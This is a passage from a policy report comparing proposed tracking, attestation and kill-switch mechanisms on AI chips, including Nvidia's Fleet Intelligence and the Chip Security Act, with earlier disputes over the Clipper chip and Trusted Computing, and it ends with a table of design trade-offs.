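Several people have compared the dispute over AI chips with older disputes, and most chose the one over Clipper, the telephone chip for which the US government kept the keys. Nvidia cited Clipper against kill switches, and supporters of chip controls cite it too. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper published five months before the tracking bill, presents Clipper as a badly designed hardware-enabled mechanism and the Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones, as a well-designed one. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* (2026) applies the comparison to a bill that would let a federal cybersecurity agency order leading AI developers to install ways to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. The article concedes that Clipper threatened the confidentiality of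 calls, whereas a shutdown function threatens the availability of systems.

A location check does little harm to either, so Clipper is a poor guide to the tracking now before Congress. Rohlf (2024) came closer to the argument over the PC, writing that the proposals for AI chips combine remote attestation with tamper detection and are conceptually very similar to DRM. Comparisons with what Schoen and Anderson argued about the PC are harder to find, so any that this report doesn't attribute to another author are inferences from the two histories.

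### The owner as adversary

Microsoft and the Trusted Computing Group spent years denying that they had designed the PC to resist its owner. Supporters of chip controls don't deny that they want AI chips to do this. Export rules are written on the assumption that some buyers will lie, and a treaty would be written on the same assumption about governments. The designers' aim is therefore public, which removes one of the main grievances of 2002.

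An AI chip that reports on its owner is also much harder to engineer, because it must withstand physical attack. According to Safford, IBM's chip didn't need to, because its job was to protect the owner's keys. CNAS had cited the iPhone's record as evidence that such hardware can resist attack. Rohlf replied that an adversary would spend far more on defeating an export control than anybody has spent on jailbreaking a phone. He also expected states to target the source code and the engineers who wrote it. He concluded that a design can work only if the attacker has to spend money again to break each chip.

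Suppose a state holds 10,000 restricted chips. If it has to extract a separate key from each, at $5,000 of laboratory work per chip, unlocking them all costs $50 million. If the chips share a firmware flaw that costs $2 million to find, the cost falls to $200 per chip, and unlocking another 10,000 with the same flaw costs almost nothing. Manufacturers usually fix such flaws with updates, but a state trying to unlock its chips would not want to install them.

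Governments can sometimes send inspectors into data centres, whereas film studios couldn't send them into their customers' living rooms. Ansari therefore argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies nuclear commitments in roughly this way. This would help between states that admit each other's inspectors, but not with smuggled chips that inspectors can't find.

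CNAS offers the iPhone's Secure Enclave as a good example, praising it for putting customers' security and privacy first and for keeping unauthorised applications off the phone. This would not have reassured the critics of the 2000s. Doctorow used the iPhone as his example of lockdown because it blocks those applications. Most buyers evidently accept the restriction, but it still limits what owners can do, and calling a chip privacy-preserving does not settle whether its owner controls it. For AI chips, the old suspicion about hidden motives mostly no longer applies, but the doubt about whether hardware can resist its owner becomes more serious.

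### A few operators instead of millions of consumers

Stallman and Schoen worried about people who would never read a specification and couldn't negotiate with Microsoft. CNAS (2024) proposed operating licences mainly for the data-centre chips that export controls already covered, and the companies that buy those chips by the thousand have lawyers and engineers. Some of them, including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN, gave Nvidia feedback as early customers while it developed its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. These buyers are also already subject to export law, whereas people could buy a home PC without a licence. The objection that a chip would report on people at home therefore has little force here.

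Chip buyers have unequal bargaining power. Nvidia's November 2026 requirement covers only neoclouds outside the United States. According to its supporters and press reports, the later text of the Chip Security Act exempts a company's chips from having to respond to a signal if the company has American headquarters and certifies that it controls them. The biggest buyers, which are mostly American, will probably face the lightest checks, while a small cloud company in Malaysia, which has the least influence in Washington, faces the heaviest.

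The number of owners may not stay small either. In October 2023, according to CNAS, the US government began requiring permission to export some consumer graphics chips and extended its licensing rules to dozens more countries. CNAS argues that such controls have to keep expanding because better chips and algorithms reduce the hardware needed for any given dangerous capability. Suppose the number of chips needed halved every year. To cover the same capabilities in five years, a rule that now applies to clusters of 100,000 chips would have to apply to clusters of about 3,000, which many universities and mid-sized companies could own.

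CNAS prefers hardware-enabled mechanisms to bans partly because officials could restrict particular uses and leave other buyers alone. That may be an advantage over bans, but a mechanism that detects dangerous training runs would also have to cover smaller clusters as those runs move onto them. The exemption for gaming chips that O'Gara and colleagues propose would protect consumers only as long as governments kept it. AI chips have few owners today, which is a good reason to treat them differently from PCs, but that reason will weaken each year as ownership spreads.

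### "Voluntary" under pressure

In December 2025 Nvidia described its monitoring software as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". On November 6, 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to register with the service to become official Nvidia partners. By the end of the month Nvidia required this of neoclouds everywhere outside the United States. The software hardly changed during that year, but customers who could at first decline it without penalty later had to give up partner status to do so. A neocloud that wants more chips probably expects that refusing the latest requirement would make them harder to get.

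Schoen predicted this outcome, but it came about differently. The bank in the earlier example waits until nearly all its customers can attest. When Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory, it covered about 100,000 chips, a small part of what the company has sold. Nvidia didn't need to wait because its customers had few other suppliers, and Congress and the prosecutors were pressing it. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* treats the announcement as a major policy shift for Huang, who had long lobbied for light controls. With one dominant seller, an optional function can become compulsory much faster than it could on the PC.

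The defenders' best reply in 2003 was that attestation would make new services possible and take nothing away. Malaysia shows how hard that argument is to apply. On November 17, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to several Southeast Asian countries. Rudometkin, the American server seller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would promise to use the software if that got its customers approved. Compared with their position in late November, this would be a new opportunity for those customers, but compared with October, it would be a condition for keeping what they already had. A government can turn such a condition into a new opportunity by tightening the rules first.

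Some proposals explicitly offer buyers something in return for accepting controls on their chips. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to define a set of security and governance features and exempt any chip that has them from new restrictions. In October 2023, the department had already asked for designs that would limit the training of large models and might qualify for an exemption. Such an offer is fairer than simply demanding the features, but its value depends on the restrictions that other buyers face, which the party making the offer also sets.

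Other researchers skip the voluntary stage. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) includes among its minimum rules that hardware under the scheme must attest to its compliance at regular intervals, with a licensing or oversight authority checking the result. The paper accepts that chips already in use, including those that can't attest, will stay outside the scheme for a long time, and argues that covering new chips as they enter service is enough. As the old chips retire, a chip that doesn't attest would look more suspicious each year, just as Schoen expected of people who declined to identify their browsers. Petrie and colleagues' sketch of how the flexible guarantee devices might spread includes a stage called "From Best Practice to Requirement".

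This lesson applies almost unchanged to AI chips. Anyone deciding whether an optional reporting function is acceptable should probably judge it as if it were compulsory.

### What could replace owner override

Owner override would defeat the purpose of a location check. If an owner could make a chip in Shenzhen attest that it was in Singapore, any smuggler could pass, just as any cheat could have passed the game server's check. Owners can keep the right to refuse to answer, but a refusal alerts the inspector, so their protection has to come from limits on the verifier.

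Some checks on AI chips limit what the chip reveals. A signal check shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing, and the receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose can confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without giving the figure. The Article 29 Working Party asked for something similar in 2004, when it wanted access to a news site to require less proof than access to a medical file.

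Schoen's idea of certifying a TPM only for named organisations also suits AI chips better than it suited PCs, because an exporter knows its customers, while a website has millions of visitors it doesn't know. A chip could respond only to its exporter and the licensing authority.

Several parties can share control of the rules. Petrie notes that hardware could require several parties to agree cryptographically before a chip can run. Ideally, a neutral inspector would visit each side and report only whether it was complying. Petrie and colleagues think states might want shared control because it is extremely difficult to find an inspector that all the major powers would trust. They want the device to do the inspector's job, and suggest that large new training runs could even need the approval of several states.

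The design also keeps the circuit that reacts to tampering, which can destroy the chip, separate from the programmable processor so that nobody can set it off remotely. An owner who has checked the design can rely on this separation more than on a promise, although the processor could still block a chip for missing an update.

The most promising replacement is a system that gives both sides proof. Under the controlled deployment that Petrie and colleagues propose, a state hosting a foreign developer's model would get private access that the developer can't revoke, and the developer would know that nobody can copy the model or strip out its safeguards. Each side has a reason to want the other's hardware to work as claimed, as do the parties to an arms control treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that the political feasibility of agreements can depend on whether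 states can tell if others are complying. It also finds that many agreements appear verifiable without speculative technology, even under pessimistic assumptions.

Under export controls, a buyer in Malaysia proves where its chips are, but the US government proves nothing in return. It could perhaps publish a record of every location query it makes, much as Apple publishes a log of its server software. The accounts of the Chip Security Act don't mention anything like this.

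Timing makes this worse. Ansari finds that the functions treaties would need most, such as secure meters and proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. One-way location checks, which owners have the least reason to welcome, will therefore arrive years before the reciprocal checks they might agree to. Schoen's diagnosis still applies to AI chips, but his remedy doesn't, and most of the substitutes are only proposals.

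### Functions added later

Critics in 2002 feared functions that the TPM specification didn't contain. Defenders correctly pointed this out, but the critics were also right to worry. New demands on the chip came nearly two decades later, some of them from game companies that had played no part in the original argument.

The likely additions to AI chips are easier to foresee. Nvidia advertised its software as a way to monitor power spikes, chip utilisation, memory bandwidth and the health of the links between chips. Ansari lists the signals researchers' classifiers have used to recognise AI training: power use, network traffic, processor core utilisation and memory bandwidth. The two lists are nearly the same, so a tool that customers install to save electricity and catch faults collects most of what a regulator would want for detecting a training run, provided that the readings reach the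 regulator in enough detail and the owner isn't disguising the work.

CNAS describes two functions that exporters could change after the sale. One limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed, and the exporter could adjust the limit as AI development methods change. The other is the operating licence, which CNAS values partly because it would force owners to keep installing updates. Updates close security holes, but they can also add new rules, and an owner who has to install every update can't accept the fixes and refuse the rules.

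The clause on kill switches in the Chip Security Act only keeps the Act from requiring one and does not forbid them, but commentators have misdescribed it. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, says that it forbids kill switches, while the writer in CyberScoop says that it mandates them. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported in August that the bill included provisions for one. CGTN's error is the most understandable, because the first House text could have led to a kill switch.

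Such a clause doesn't bind Congress, where members have already proposed a shutdown power over AI systems in a separate bill. It also doesn't restrict what officials may do with the data. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, finds it easy to imagine the 2025 bill leading to a government database of chips, and adds that even without one the authorities could subpoena the exporters' location records. A stronger law would specify what officials may use the data for and make the power expire unless Congress renewed it.

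Leaving a function out of the hardware is a better safeguard than either. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a new hardware function would take at least 3.7 years to reach most leading chips, so owners would have warning. The next update to software they already run could add a new report. The fear of added uses therefore carries over to AI chips, and it is most reasonable where the function depends on software that the maker can change.

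### The red button

In 2003 Anderson imagined an American president with a button that could turn off all the PCs in China. He was wrong about the PC, because the TPM gave nobody such a button. In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over a similar fear and demanded documentation of an alleged backdoor in the H20 chip, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, denied that any backdoor existed.

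Beijing had other reasons for the inquiry, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so the summons isn't proof that officials believed the allegation. The suspicion didn't end the trade either. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the company made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026. But the fear had some basis. Besides the bill, CGTN could cite a Reuters report that people had found tracking devices in products from Dell and Supermicro. Buyers who have read about hidden trackers won't easily believe that an open location check is the only tracker in a chip.

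American allies have less reason to fear a shutdown, but they have considered the possibility. Kellerman compares AI chips with the F-35, an American fighter jet that several European air forces fly. Rumours that the United States could disable the jet remotely were false, but it depends on maintenance, software updates and targeting data that pass through the United States, which could cut them off. An AI chip that stops working unless it receives a signed update every three months would put its owner in a similar position, even without a remote off switch.

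Kellerman says that combining tracking with remote disablement would transfer enormous power to one country. Smuggling is still a serious problem for Washington. He cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, or about 10% of China's capacity for training AI. Higher estimates reach 40%. A location check would address smuggling without any power to disable chips, which is a good argument for keeping the two functions separate.

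Distrust also threatens the mechanisms themselves, because they work only if buyers stay with the suppliers that install them. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe to look for alternatives, and companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit even if their products are no better. The shift will take time. The European Union wants a fifth of world chip manufacturing by 2030, but an estimate that Kellerman cites puts it on course for 11.7%. China kept most foreign TPMs out and designed its own, and it has far more reason to do the same with AI chips. Rohlf observed that a control gives no protection if an adversary can get equally capable chips without it.

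Ansari also argues that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies make the chips, and that this period may last about as long as the research and rollout will take. A unilateral kill switch could shorten that period by giving other countries a stronger motive to leave the supply chain.

Anderson's remark has therefore held up better than most of his list. The button he described never existed on the PC, but researchers have proposed off-switches for AI chips, and fear of one could affect what other countries buy and build. Sharing control among several states would address that fear, but a US licence that Washington alone can withhold would confirm it.

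### Trusting the maker

The Trusted Computing Group conceded in 2003 that it couldn't completely rule out a manufacturer building a TPM that leaked its keys. Nvidia has a harder task, because it is trying to show that a far larger chip contains no hidden circuit. A circuit the size of one licence-checking block in Petrie's off-switch design would use only one two-millionth of an H100's transistors. The documents the Chinese regulator demanded could describe the design but couldn't prove that the factory had followed it.

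Nvidia wrote in 2025 that product security requires independent validation as well as internal testing. In May 2026 it published the code of the Fleet Intelligence program that customers install, so anyone can check what the program collects and sends. This improves on Clipper, whose encryption algorithm the government kept secret. But the published code doesn't include the chip's firmware or the cloud service that receives the reports, and the proof that a chip is genuine still depends on Nvidia's signing keys.

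The outsider who receives the reports also has to rely on a company with a conflict of interest, which banks and studios didn't. Chip makers had nothing to gain from piracy, but the company the Commerce Department has to trust makes and sells the chips, runs the servers that track them, and loses a customer whenever it finds a smuggler. Bloomberg's report that Nvidia's disclosures about Megaspeed were about 50,000 chips short shows why this conflict matters, whatever the cause of the gap. The Trusted Computing Group advises keeping the chip's maker and the operator apart for cloud servers. Similarly, somebody other than Nvidia could run the servers that measure distance and hold the list of chips.

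Petrie and colleagues would go further and put the checking into a separate processor. Ansari notes that they recommend open-source security designs for it, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. They also want all the parties to be able to monitor its supply chain. The German government made a similar request in 2003, asking that the TPM stay separate from the main processor so that laboratories could test it. Ansari points out that one processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks but is also a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much speed an AI chip would lose if all its traffic went through it.

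Trust in the maker was an unsolved problem in 2003 and still is. It now affects both the US government and foreign buyers, which may help because they share an interest in independent checks on Nvidia.

### What each protection costs

Researchers have proposed most of the protections in the table, some of them for PCs. The matches between these protections and the objections of the 1990s and 2000s are again inferences, as is what the verifier would give up under each protection.

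| Design choice | Older objection it answers | What it costs the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The chip reports only that it is in a permitted area, or that a model is below a limit | Outsiders can follow a machine and its owner (Pentium III) | It can't tell where a missing chip went or how close a developer came to the limit |
| Only named verifiers can question a chip | Any website can demand a quote (Schoen) | Other agencies and allied governments can't run their own checks |
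| The rules cover only large data-centre clusters | People lose control of their own computers (Stallman) | Smaller clusters escape, and they become more capable every year |
| Several parties must approve each change to the rules | Whoever writes the software controls the machine (Anderson) | Changes take longer, and one party may be able to block an urgent one |
| The maker publishes the design and the code | Nobody can examine a secret algorithm (Clipper) | Attackers can study the design too |
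| Independent inspectors test samples and check seals | Owners can't tell whether a chip follows its specification (Weis and Bogk) | Inspections cost money and usually find tampering only afterwards |
| Nothing in the chip lets an outsider stop it | One government could turn off another country's computers (Anderson) | It can find a diverted chip but can't stop it from working |
| The law names the permitted uses of the data and expires | Companies and courts will find new uses once the function exists (Green, Anderson) | It has to go back to the legislature for each new use |
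| Somebody other than the maker receives the reports | Everything depends on the manufacturer's honesty (Schoen) | It has to pay for and protect a separate system |
| The verifier proves something in return | Companies set conditions that customers can't refuse (EFF) | It has to open some of its own chips or records to the other side |
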